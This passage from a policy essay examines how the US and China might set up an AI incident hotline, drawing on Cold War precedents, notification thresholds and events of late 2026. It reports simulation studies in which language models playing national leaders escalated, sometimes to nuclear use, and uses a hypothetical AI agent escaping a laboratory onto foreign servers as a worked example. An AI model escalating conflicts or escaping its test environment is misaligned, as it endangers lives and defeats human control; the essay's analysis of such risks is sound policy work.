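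An incident involving an autonomous weapon might go through the phases as follows. An unmanned American patrol boat in the South China Sea wrongly classifies a Chinese coastguard cutter's turn as the start of an attack (initiation). It rams the cutter (action), and four sailors die (effect). A Chinese frigate sinks the boat and jams every American drone nearby (response). The drones' software treats jamming as a prelude to attack, so they close in on the frigate, starting a second crisis before the first is over. All this might take less than an hour, but engineers might need two days with the boat's data to explain the original mistake.

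Any of Sisson's seven causes could have produced the same collision, so the Chinese captain cannot infer the cause from what he saw. Only the Americans can find it out, and they will not do so in time. In the first few minutes, Washington's most useful message would be that it did not order the collision and does not yet know the cause. Any government would find that uncomfortable to say, and one that had ordered the collision would say the same.

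In a reply published with Sisson's essay, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants crisis channels to include technical checks that can tell a genuine malfunction from a hostile act. He also points out that human control of these systems is often nominal, because the person in charge merely approves the machine's recommendations. If an officer approved the ramming in two seconds, it would be hard to tell whether a technical failure or a government's decision had caused it. In another reply, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, adds that outsiders can rarely tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, so the Chinese captain might not know that he was dealing with an AI event.

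Sisson's phases fit weapons best and apply fairly easily to cyber intrusions. They work less well for stolen model weights or a leap in capability, where a rival may observe no action and may respond out of fear of what comes next.

### How AI could change the response

Whether the fourth phase ends in talks or fighting depends on leaders and their advisers, and some of the advice may come from AI. Several experiments are relevant here, although none reproduces a real crisis.

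Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a wargame with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). They varied whether teams had a cyber weapon that worked against the rival's nuclear command system, and whether their own system had a similar weakness. Fear of their own weakness gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. Confidence in a cyber weapon was more dangerous, because it encouraged teams to target the rival's nuclear forces. To a lesser extent, weakness encouraged teams to automate the decision to launch or delegate it in advance. If the same holds for AI, a power that has made a leap in capability may be more dangerous in the short run than a rival that fears that leap.

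Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested the effect of advice directly in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with recommendations from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Many senior officials probably belong to the group that knows a little. But the participants were members of the public doing a short task, with no rival government involved and no lives at stake.

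In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Max Lamparth and colleagues had teams drawn from 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same crisis. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on which model was used and how the researchers set up the task. When the models simulated a team's discussion, the imaginary advisers agreed with each other far too easily. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. An official who asked a model to represent a divided cabinet might therefore hear only one side of the argument.

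Experiments in which language models play against each other have produced more alarming results. In Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues' 2024 study, five models each ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study is now out of date, since its models date from 2023 or earlier and one of them had no safety training.

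Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the much stronger GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state and chose its moves from a ladder of actions that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 21 games and 329 turns:

- at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare
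- no model ever surrendered or gave way, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence
- threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance
- in 18 games, an accident took some action further than the model had intended.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and won none of them. In games with a known end point, it escalated sharply towards the end and won three-quarters of the time. This is a reason to worry about ultimatums, though the evidence comes from a handful of games played by one model.

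None of these experiments can be used to estimate how likely a war is. Payne's models could choose nuclear options but had no cities to lose, and the rules set how often accidents happened. The models also acted alone, whereas in a real crisis a model would more likely draft options for officials who could ignore it. Human players, too, know that the crisis isn't real. Experiments like these are more useful for identifying mistakes to look for, such as false consensus among simulated advisers or a rush to act before a deadline.

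### Where to set the threshold

Governments could judge an event by how severe it is, whether it reaches across borders, how uncertain its cause is, and how much time is left before someone acts. The first two determine whether another government has a stake in the event, and the last two determine how quickly that government needs to hear about it. Reach should include blame as well as harm, because a failure that damages only one country can still start a crisis if that country thinks another caused it.

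The International Health Regulations of 2005 are a good model from public health. They require a country to ask four questions about an outbreak, namely whether its impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it might spread abroad, and whether it might lead to limits on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. Nobody has to calculate a probability, which would be a great advantage in AI because, as Sisson notes, there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely any AI-powered military crisis is.

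Sisson suggests two alternatives to ranking dangers by probability and seriousness. Governments could count the foreseeable ways each type of system might cause a crisis, or start with the systems closest to military use. Sun would combine methods, dealing first with systems that are nearly ready and monitoring the rest. These are sensible ways to plan, but they would not tell a duty officer whether to contact the other government about a particular event.

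According to Lim and Kok, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the planned US–China channel would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security. That threshold seems too loose, since it might include almost anything. By 12 November, with the channel still in development, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described its scope as serious incidents involving each country's superintelligence models. Read literally, that would exclude the patrol boat, which could run on quite modest software. Neither description mentions uncertainty about the cause, although several of these events are dangerous because people could misread their causes.

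If governments set the threshold too low, they will stop paying attention. In the 18 months to June 1980, the American missile-warning centre recorded about 3,700 minor alarms and about 150 more serious false ones, of which four led to a higher state of alert. American officers coped because sorting alarms was their job and they could check other sensors. A foreign duty officer would have less information and less patience. Suppose that a government notices 1,000 AI incidents a year and that five of them could grow into crises:

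| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous incidents reported | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Other incidents reported | 10%, or about 100 | 1%, or about 10 |
| Share of alerts that matter | About 1 in 21 | About 2 in 7 |

These invented numbers illustrate a real trade-off. The high threshold makes people much more likely to take each alert seriously, but it leaves one potential crisis a year unreported.

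Frequent alerts also give away secrets, because each one reveals something about what the sender can detect. Kahl warns that the openness needed to build confidence could create real or perceived security weaknesses, and that this might discourage governments from cooperating at all.

If the threshold is too high, warnings come late. The first known cases of SARS, a lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002, but the Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. By that summer the disease had infected about 8,000 people in more than two dozen countries and killed nearly 800. The outbreak strongly influenced the 2005 rules.

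Two levels of contact would probably work better than one. Technical staff could exchange routine notes about minor incidents, and governments could save urgent calls for events whose cause is unclear and where the other side might act within hours. For urgent events it makes sense to err on the side of warning, because the embarrassment of a false alarm is much less serious than a war that a warning could have prevented. When months are available, governments can find out more first.

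The table applies the four tests to the imaginary patrol boat and to two real events from late 2026. The judgements are inferred from public accounts.

| | Patrol boat rams a cutter | US outages, November 2026 | Cryptographic weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Deaths | Flights grounded nationwide | Possibly enormous, but no known harm yet |
| Cross-border reach | Direct harm | Mostly suspicion | Any country using the affected algorithms |
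| Uncertainty about the cause | High | High at first | Low |
| Time left | Minutes or hours | Hours or days | Probably months |
| Best handling | Call at once | Investigate, and be ready to ask | Plan a disclosure |

### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had outages. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide halt to flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. AI did play an indirect part in at least the NSA's outage. The director of national intelligence attributed it to software patching, which organisations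 were rushing because AI had found so many flaws.

Trump landed in China on 18 November to meet Xi and Putin the next day (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). If American officials had announced that week that they suspected a foreign attack, the summit could have turned into a confrontation.

Washington had no reason to warn anyone, because the harm was mostly at home. It might have had reason to ask Beijing or Moscow about the failure if investigators had found signs of an intruder. Even then, asking would have revealed that the United States could not explain a failure inside its own codebreaking agency. If Washington had asked about every large outage without such signs, the recipients would soon have ignored its queries. The evidence released so far supports officials' public approach of looking for a cause before naming a culprit.

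### The cryptographic weaknesses

The second case is harder. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

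The US government was the first to hear that AI companies were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about this progress in private conversations that began in the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused.

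Britain also learned of the discovery privately. Its National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery on 3 December and said its American partner had shared it through classified channels, but did not say when (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

There is no public sign that anyone told China about the weaknesses in advance. The NSA issued its public warning on 2 December, and Xinhua's *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026) reported it from Beijing the next day. Someone may have secretly warned the Chinese government earlier, but the American fear of theft makes that unlikely. The Chinese government probably learned of the weaknesses when everyone else did, unless its spies had already discovered them.

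The public warnings were confusing. The NSA said that the discoveries posed a "significant threat" to encryption (The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had added to the confusion two days earlier by publishing a separate discovery, a theoretical attack on the newer standards. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to work out how serious the problem was while the price of Bitcoin plunged. The two official statements can both be true, since a flaw may be grave but difficult to exploit. But a foreign government trying to read American intentions would have found it hard to tell whether the danger was immediate or years away.

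This event was worth raising with China if judged only by its severity and reach. If Chinese banks use the affected algorithms, they are as exposed as American ones, and an attack on them could spread through the world's financial system. The weaknesses have always existed, so a Chinese laboratory might find them too, and secrecy can only delay that.

But a detailed private warning would have given Beijing a possible weapon, and it would have required the NSA to help protect systems that it may be trying to read. The public warning avoided the first problem because it did not explain how an attack would work. It still gave Chinese engineers the same useful advice as everyone else, which was to move to newer cryptography. It could not reassure Beijing that the NSA was not already using the weaknesses against China. A private denial would hardly have helped, because the NSA would say the same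 thing if it were reading every message.

The delay is easier to criticise. The companies have withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, but VandeHei's account suggests that American officials knew for months that something like this might be coming. They could have used that time to urge the world to change algorithms faster without mentioning a discovery, although a sudden campaign might have revealed it. The argument for a private call to Beijing would become much stronger if criminals began to exploit the weaknesses, because both governments would then need to protect the same kinds of systems within days.

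## Setting up and using a channel for warnings

If American officials had wanted to warn Beijing about the cryptographic weaknesses, they would probably have had to improvise. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up an incident channel, a standing line for warnings and questions about AI incidents, but by early December there was no public sign that it was working. The equipment for such a line is cheap, but making sure that someone with authority answers in a crisis is much harder, and the two governments have struggled with that for 25 years.

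### Two Cold War models

During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The Soviet ambassador in Washington relied on Western Union, which sent a bicycle messenger to collect his coded telegrams. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened that August. It used teleprinters rather than the red telephone shown in films, with a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a backup radio link through Tangier. Text suited the purpose because interpreters make mistakes in live conversation and writing gives leaders time to think.

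The United States and the Soviet Union first made serious use of the hotline in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, wrote on the first morning, and the two sides exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On the fourth day Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told Kosygin over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders watching the American fleet might otherwise have thought that the United States was entering the war. Leaders can also use a hotline to make threats. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria.

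The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handle more routine work. The two governments agreed to create them in September 1987 and opened them the following year, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet Defence Ministry. Duty officers work round the clock and exchange notices in fixed formats. Under the New START arms treaty alone, they exchanged more than 25,000 notices. Russia stopped most of these in 2023, when it suspended its participation in the treaty, but said it would keep announcing its long-range missile launches.

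In 2013 the United States and Russia added cyber incidents to the work of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. Three years later the Obama administration used the link between the centres to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. This is probably the closest precedent for an AI incident channel, although the message was a protest rather than a report of an accident.

An AI channel needs something like both models, with a desk that handles routine technical notes every week and a way to reach leaders within minutes. The routine work also keeps the urgent line working, because officers who exchange notices every day know each other's habits and soon spot a fault.

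### Staff, triggers and content

Robert McNamara, Johnson's defence secretary, later recalled that a duty officer phoned him in 1967 to say that Kosygin wanted to reach the president. The officer called him because the hotline ended in the Pentagon and nobody had extended it to the White House. Four years of successful tests had not exposed the problem because operators tested only the machines.

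With AI, it is less obvious which office should answer the line. A finance ministry could deal with an attack on banks, and defence officials with a collision between a drone and a ship, but neither could explain why a model had misbehaved. The laboratory that built the model might be able to, so the duty desk needs the power to reach the laboratory's engineers at any hour and get an answer. The desk also needs permission to send a short first message without asking a minister. Politicians may dislike this, because even a short message can commit the country to an account of events.

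Officials also have to agree on when to send a message. Wang Zhiyuan (2026), in *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, a commentary on the September agreement, describes a dispute over who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security. Wang says Beijing insists on reciprocity and does not want Washington to set the threshold for both. One solution would be to let either side ask about any event it considers serious, even if the other disagrees. Another comes from a 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, which covers "unexplained" incidents as well as accidental and unauthorised ones, so a government can send a warning before it knows the cause.

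The first message should keep what the sender knows apart from what it suspects. Suppose that an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and reaches the servers of a Chinese port operator. A useful warning from Washington might make six points:

- An agent left a test environment at 02:10 UTC and is running on at least 40 machines in China.
- No part of the US government ordered this.
- The laboratory does not yet know why it happened or whether there are more copies.
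- Chinese engineers can recognise the agent by the following network traffic and files.
- The laboratory has cut off the agent's access to its own servers and asks the port operator to isolate the infected machines.
- The next message will come at 04:10 UTC, even if there is nothing new to report.

The fourth point is risky because the details might help Chinese engineers study an American model. It is also the most useful, because it lets the recipient act on the warning and check part of it.

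In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state media, listed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* what it thought remained to be settled: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what should happen if one side failed to comply. It also wanted the two governments to begin by defining a major risk and a serious loss of control. Starting with definitions is logical, but it could delay the line for years. The 1963 agreement set up the hotline simply for use "in time of emergency", and both sides recognised an emergency in 1967 without needing a definition.

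### Authentication, deadlines and next steps

A forged warning could be worse than none. On the hotline, each government prepared the random tapes used to encode its own messages, and its embassy delivered copies to the other side. Forgery is a greater threat to an AI channel, because AI can imitate an official's voice or face. This is another reason to use text, sent over dedicated circuits and encrypted with keys that diplomats carry by hand. If the keys are random, properly used and never reused, they also protect messages against any mathematical discovery, an advantage that would have seemed unimportant before the announcements of December 2026. But authentication only proves who sent a message, not that the message is true.

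The channel needs separate deadlines for acknowledging a message and for answering it. A duty officer could confirm receipt within perhaps 15 minutes, and a first answer could follow within two hours, even if only to report that officials were still investigating. A tighter deadline for the full answer would push officials to guess. If Washington blamed a software fault and then had to change its story, Beijing would have good reason to doubt the second version.

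After that, engineers on both sides need a way to talk directly, and the harmed government needs to say how long it will wait before taking countermeasures. Someone also has to decide when the incident is over. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that no public statement covered who would staff the US–China channel or what would follow an alert.

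The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a more ambitious crisis mechanism, in which the two governments define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and the theft of models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* rejects this as more than the next phase can reasonably achieve, and warns against treating the talks as arms control. A narrower channel seems right for a first version. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 without agreed red lines, and would not have had it by 1967 if they had waited to agree on them.

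### When nobody answers

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing at a military airfield on the island. A hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998, but Chinese officials did not take the American ambassador's calls, and he did not get a meeting at the Foreign Ministry until about 12 hours after the collision. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until the ambassador delivered a letter that twice used the words "very sorry".

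Chinese officials may have left the phone unanswered because they had no approved position to give, rather than out of hostility. Chinese leaders make such decisions collectively, and their first account came from the military, which blamed the American pilot. A deadline for acknowledgement would help, because a duty officer can confirm receipt while the leaders are still arguing.

In August 2022, Beijing closed several channels with Washington to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The Chinese Foreign Ministry cancelled three sets of military talks, including those between regional commanders, and suspended cooperation on five other subjects, among them climate change and drugs. Chinese officers also reportedly left calls from the Pentagon's leaders unanswered. The two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November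 2023. Better equipment would not have kept the channels open, because Beijing closed them deliberately.

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, who refused. A few days later China's Defence Ministry said it had refused because the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Diplomats did stay in touch. The day before the shootdown, China had publicly expressed regret and described the balloon as a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course.

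Few Americans believed this. American officials later thought that the wind might have diverted the balloon, but that it was still a spy balloon. An AI incident could easily involve the same mixture of accident and intent. If a Chinese cyber tool built to watch one American company spread by accident to a hospital, Beijing could truthfully say that it had not meant to harm the hospital, and would have every reason not to mention the spying.

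### Why Beijing distrusts hotlines

Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in the Biden White House, complained in 2021 that hotlines to Beijing had rung for hours in an empty room. One reason for China's reluctance is that many Chinese strategists think a hotline makes American patrols near China's coast safer for the United States and therefore encourages more of them. They compare it to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. Most of the dangerous encounters happen near that coast, as Chinese ships and aircraft seldom approach California. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, said that accidents would stop if foreign warships and aircraft stayed away.

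American officials reply that the patrols are lawful and will continue with or without a hotline. If so, Beijing's refusal to talk does not reduce the patrols and makes any accident more dangerous. Austin told the same conference that dialogue was "not a reward" but a necessity. The American argument is strong if the number of patrols is fixed. It may not be quite fixed, because a commander who expects a phone call to settle an accident may accept slightly more risk, though nobody has measured this effect. The same difficulty arose in the stag hunt, where making mutual haste less bad also made caution less attractive.

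With AI, the risks are less one-sided. People around the world run Chinese open-weight models, so Beijing may have to explain an accident as often as it receives an explanation. That might be why it accepted an incident channel fairly quickly. But Chinese commentators said in July 2026 that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI whatever happened in the talks. From that point of view, a channel for excusing American accidents while American export controls continue is another way to make American risk-taking safer.

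### From Geneva to New York

Fudan University traces the AI channel to November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides announced no joint measures. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

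Military contacts recovered first. After Trump met Xi in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the two militaries would set up new channels to "de-conflict and de-escalate", according to Charter 97's *U.S. And China To Open Military-to-military Communication Channels* (2025). Progress seems to have been slow, since almost a year later the two governments had still only agreed to sign a memorandum on military crisis communications.

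AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The proposal for an incident channel became public on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York.

Early accounts disagreed about how far the United States and China had got in setting up a channel for warnings. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that officials had discussed creating one, and Lim and Kok described a proposal. In a television interview the next day, Bessent said that both sides had agreed to a hotline or "incident line" and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. Phoenix Television's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* carried his remarks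 in China.

Wang links the proposal to a near miss. On 18 September CNN reported that in the spring an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesman said he did not know of the matter.

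Wang's evidence for the link is that the talks came two days after the story. This is weak evidence, because Reuters had reported plans for an AI dialogue in July. The near miss may still have worried officials who knew about it earlier. The near miss also shows the limits of a channel, because a human analyst stopped the operation and no foreign government took part. If Washington had asked Beijing what was on board, Beijing would have denied the report whether or not it was true.

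China's Commerce Ministry announced on 24 September that the New York meeting had included the first AI dialogue under the China-US trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade consultations are an odd place for a crisis line, though trade officials have easy access to both leaders and their talks continued through a bad period in the relationship. But a fight over tariffs could now stop work on AI warnings too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

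### Two versions of one agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that day that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line. The White House (2026) published the agreement a few hours later in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China*. The Chinese State Council published its own version the next day, and ChinaTechNews quotes both.

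| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed on their establishment |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
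| Staff, deadlines or follow-up | None | None |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese government's own text did not use that term, and neither did Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

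The difference is harmless if American officials use "SI" for all AI, as Trump does, but a literal reading of the term would exclude accidents like the imaginary patrol boat's. The dates are a bigger problem, because an exchange in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

Berkowitz also points out that it was unclear what kind of incident and what kind of notice were meant. Both governments have promised to create a channel, but as far as the public evidence shows, neither has promised to use it for any particular event.

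The military memorandum is a separate commitment. China's Foreign Ministry said the two sides would sign it to strengthen crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An accident with an autonomous weapon might therefore fall under either channel. Unless the two governments decide which one to use, each could wait for the other to call on a different channel.

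### Whether the talks met and the line opened

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American position in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the coming meeting in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, including an exchange of methods for testing models. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

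Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the same day as the three-power summit with Putin that NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026) calls the first of its kind. Back in the United States, Bessent named one result on AI, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report of his remarks contains nothing about a session of the AI dialogue or the opening of the channel.

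Other business from the September summit is better documented. China's Commerce Ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November and that its working group on agriculture would meet soon (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). There seems to have been no similar announcement about AI. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin published Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a column on what the AI dialogue should discuss next. A photo caption beside it still described the next round as due that month.

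There is no public confirmation that the November dialogue met as a separate session, or that anyone can yet send a warning through the channel. Officials may well have discussed AI privately in Shenzhen, and a government might open a security line without announcing it. But both governments have been keen to show progress, and a working hotline would have been easy to announce. The most likely explanation is that they have agreed on the idea and are still arguing about the details. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

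### How much a reassurance is worth

Suppose the line does open, and Chinese officials find the escaped American AI agent on the port operator's servers. They think there is a 30% chance it was an attack. They also think Washington would send a reassurance after 90% of accidents and, because lying is easy, after 50% of attacks.

In 1,000 such cases there would be 300 attacks and 700 accidents. The officials would receive a reassurance after 150 of the attacks and 630 of the accidents, or 780 times in all. The chance that a reassurance follows an attack is therefore 150 ÷ 780, or about 19%. There would be silence in the other 220 cases, of which 150 are attacks, so silence raises the chance of an attack to about 68%. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

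*P*(attack | message) = (0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.19

A reassurance is more credible when it is backed by an act that an attacker would not want to perform. Such a message is called a costly signal. If only 10% of attackers would send it, the recipient can lower its estimate of the chance of an attack to under 5%. The table also includes two less reassuring cases.

| Situation | Message sent and received after an accident | Message sent and received after an attack | Chance of attack if a message arrives | Chance of attack if none arrives |
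|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap message | 90% | 50% | 19% | 68% |
| Costly message | 90% | 10% | Under 5% | 79% |
| Cheap message, but the line loses half of them | 45% | 25% | 19% | 37% |
| Cheap message, but laboratories hide most accidents from their government | 30% | 50% | 42% | 23% |

Silence on an unreliable line means little, because the message may have been lost. Regular tests make that explanation less likely, so a missing message on a line that works perfectly is much more alarming than having no line at all, in which case the officials would have stayed at 30%. Governments that open a reliable channel and then fail to use it may therefore be worse off. When Beijing failed to answer in the past, American officials could at least put it down to habit.

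In the last row, a prompt and confident reassurance would be a reason for suspicion. If OpenAI or another laboratory usually tried to fix an escape quietly, the US government would not know about most accidents in time to send a reassurance, but it would always know about its own attacks. Chinese officials could therefore fairly ask how it had found out so quickly. For an international channel to work, laboratories must first tell their own governments about escapes.

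These percentages are invented, and real officials would not agree on them. A Chinese official who thought Washington would always deny an attack might put both sending rates at 90%, and the message would then leave the chance at 30%. What comes with the message therefore matters.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can accept a loss immediately, or it can tie its hands so that it will suffer a loss later if it has lied. In an AI incident, the best immediate sacrifice is probably to hand over the means of finding and stopping the agent, because an attacker who did that would disable its own weapon. Washington could also shut down the model involved, at some cost to the company that sells it. To tie its hands, it could state publicly that the escape was an accident and promise Chinese investigators the laboratory's records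 by a certain date.

Honest governments may refuse to release records that can reveal trade secrets, or to order a shutdown that can cut off millions of customers. If only 60% of them sent a message backed by such measures, receiving one would still lower the chance of an attack to about 7%, while not receiving one would raise it to only 49%. The sensible sequence is to send a message without evidence within minutes, then the evidence as soon as lawyers and engineers can release it.

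### Judging the channel from outside

Most of what passes through such a line would be secret, but outsiders can look for four signs.

| Sign | What would count | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | Each government names an office that answers at all hours | Bessent leads for the United States; neither side has named a duty office |
| Published triggers | Both governments publish the same list of events | Only general phrases, such as "serious incidents" |
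| Regular tests | The two sides announce that tests have taken place | None announced |
| Answered calls | Either side confirms a prompt reply to a real warning | None known |

Some of these signs are easier to produce than others. A government can quickly name an office without giving it any power, as McNamara's discovery in 1967 suggests. Published triggers are better evidence because the other side can complain if a trigger is met and no warning comes, though the two governments might reasonably keep the most revealing triggers secret.

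Tests of the channel are more convincing if they include the people who would make the decisions. In a useful exercise, an American officer would send a mock warning at 3 a.m. Beijing time, and the two sides would measure how long the warning took to reach someone who could order a shutdown.

Answered calls are the best evidence that the line works, but they are also the hardest to observe. Governments tend to complain when the other side refuses to talk, as the Pentagon did within days of the balloon's destruction. If a serious cross-border AI incident became public and neither government complained about the other's silence, that would be mild evidence that the line had worked. The evidence would be stronger if the incident happened during a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, when Beijing would be most tempted not to answer.

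## Building trust through limited agreements

A warning from a rival is easier to believe if the rival has kept smaller promises. Governments use confidence-building measures to create such a record. Each side makes a limited commitment that the other can check, watches what the other does, and then extends or withdraws its cooperation. Neither has to trust the other at the start, because the first commitments are small enough that a broken one does little harm.

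### How a record builds up

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 30% chance that China is a reliable partner and a 70% chance that it is an opportunist. If a large commitment would gain the United States 1 when China kept its side and lose it 2 when China did not, it would be worth making only if the chance of reliability were above two-thirds. A small commitment that would gain 0.2 or lose 0.05 would be worth making if that chance were above 20%, so at 30% only the small commitment is worthwhile.

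Suppose a reliable partner keeps small promises 95% of the time and an opportunist keeps them half the time. One kept promise raises Washington's estimate that Beijing is reliable from 30% to 45%, a second to 61%, and a third to 75%, which is high enough for the large commitment. If Beijing broke the first promise, the estimate would fall to about 4%.

But a patient opportunist would keep every small promise and cheat on the large one, so the estimate would never rise above 30% however many promises Beijing kept. Commitments are therefore safer if each is worth having for its own sake and each side would lose something if the other withdrew.

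President Kennedy took a step of this kind in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Moscow could check this, because atmospheric tests leave detectable fallout. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such tests. Rivals do not always reciprocate. In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and dozens of countries made the same promise, but Russia and China did not.

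### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet crews routinely harassed each other at sea by aiming guns at passing ships, cutting across each other's bows and flying low over decks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The historian David Winkler, whose work the U.S. Naval Institute summarises, blames the harassment on the growth of the Soviet navy after the Cuban missile crisis and on the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets closer together.

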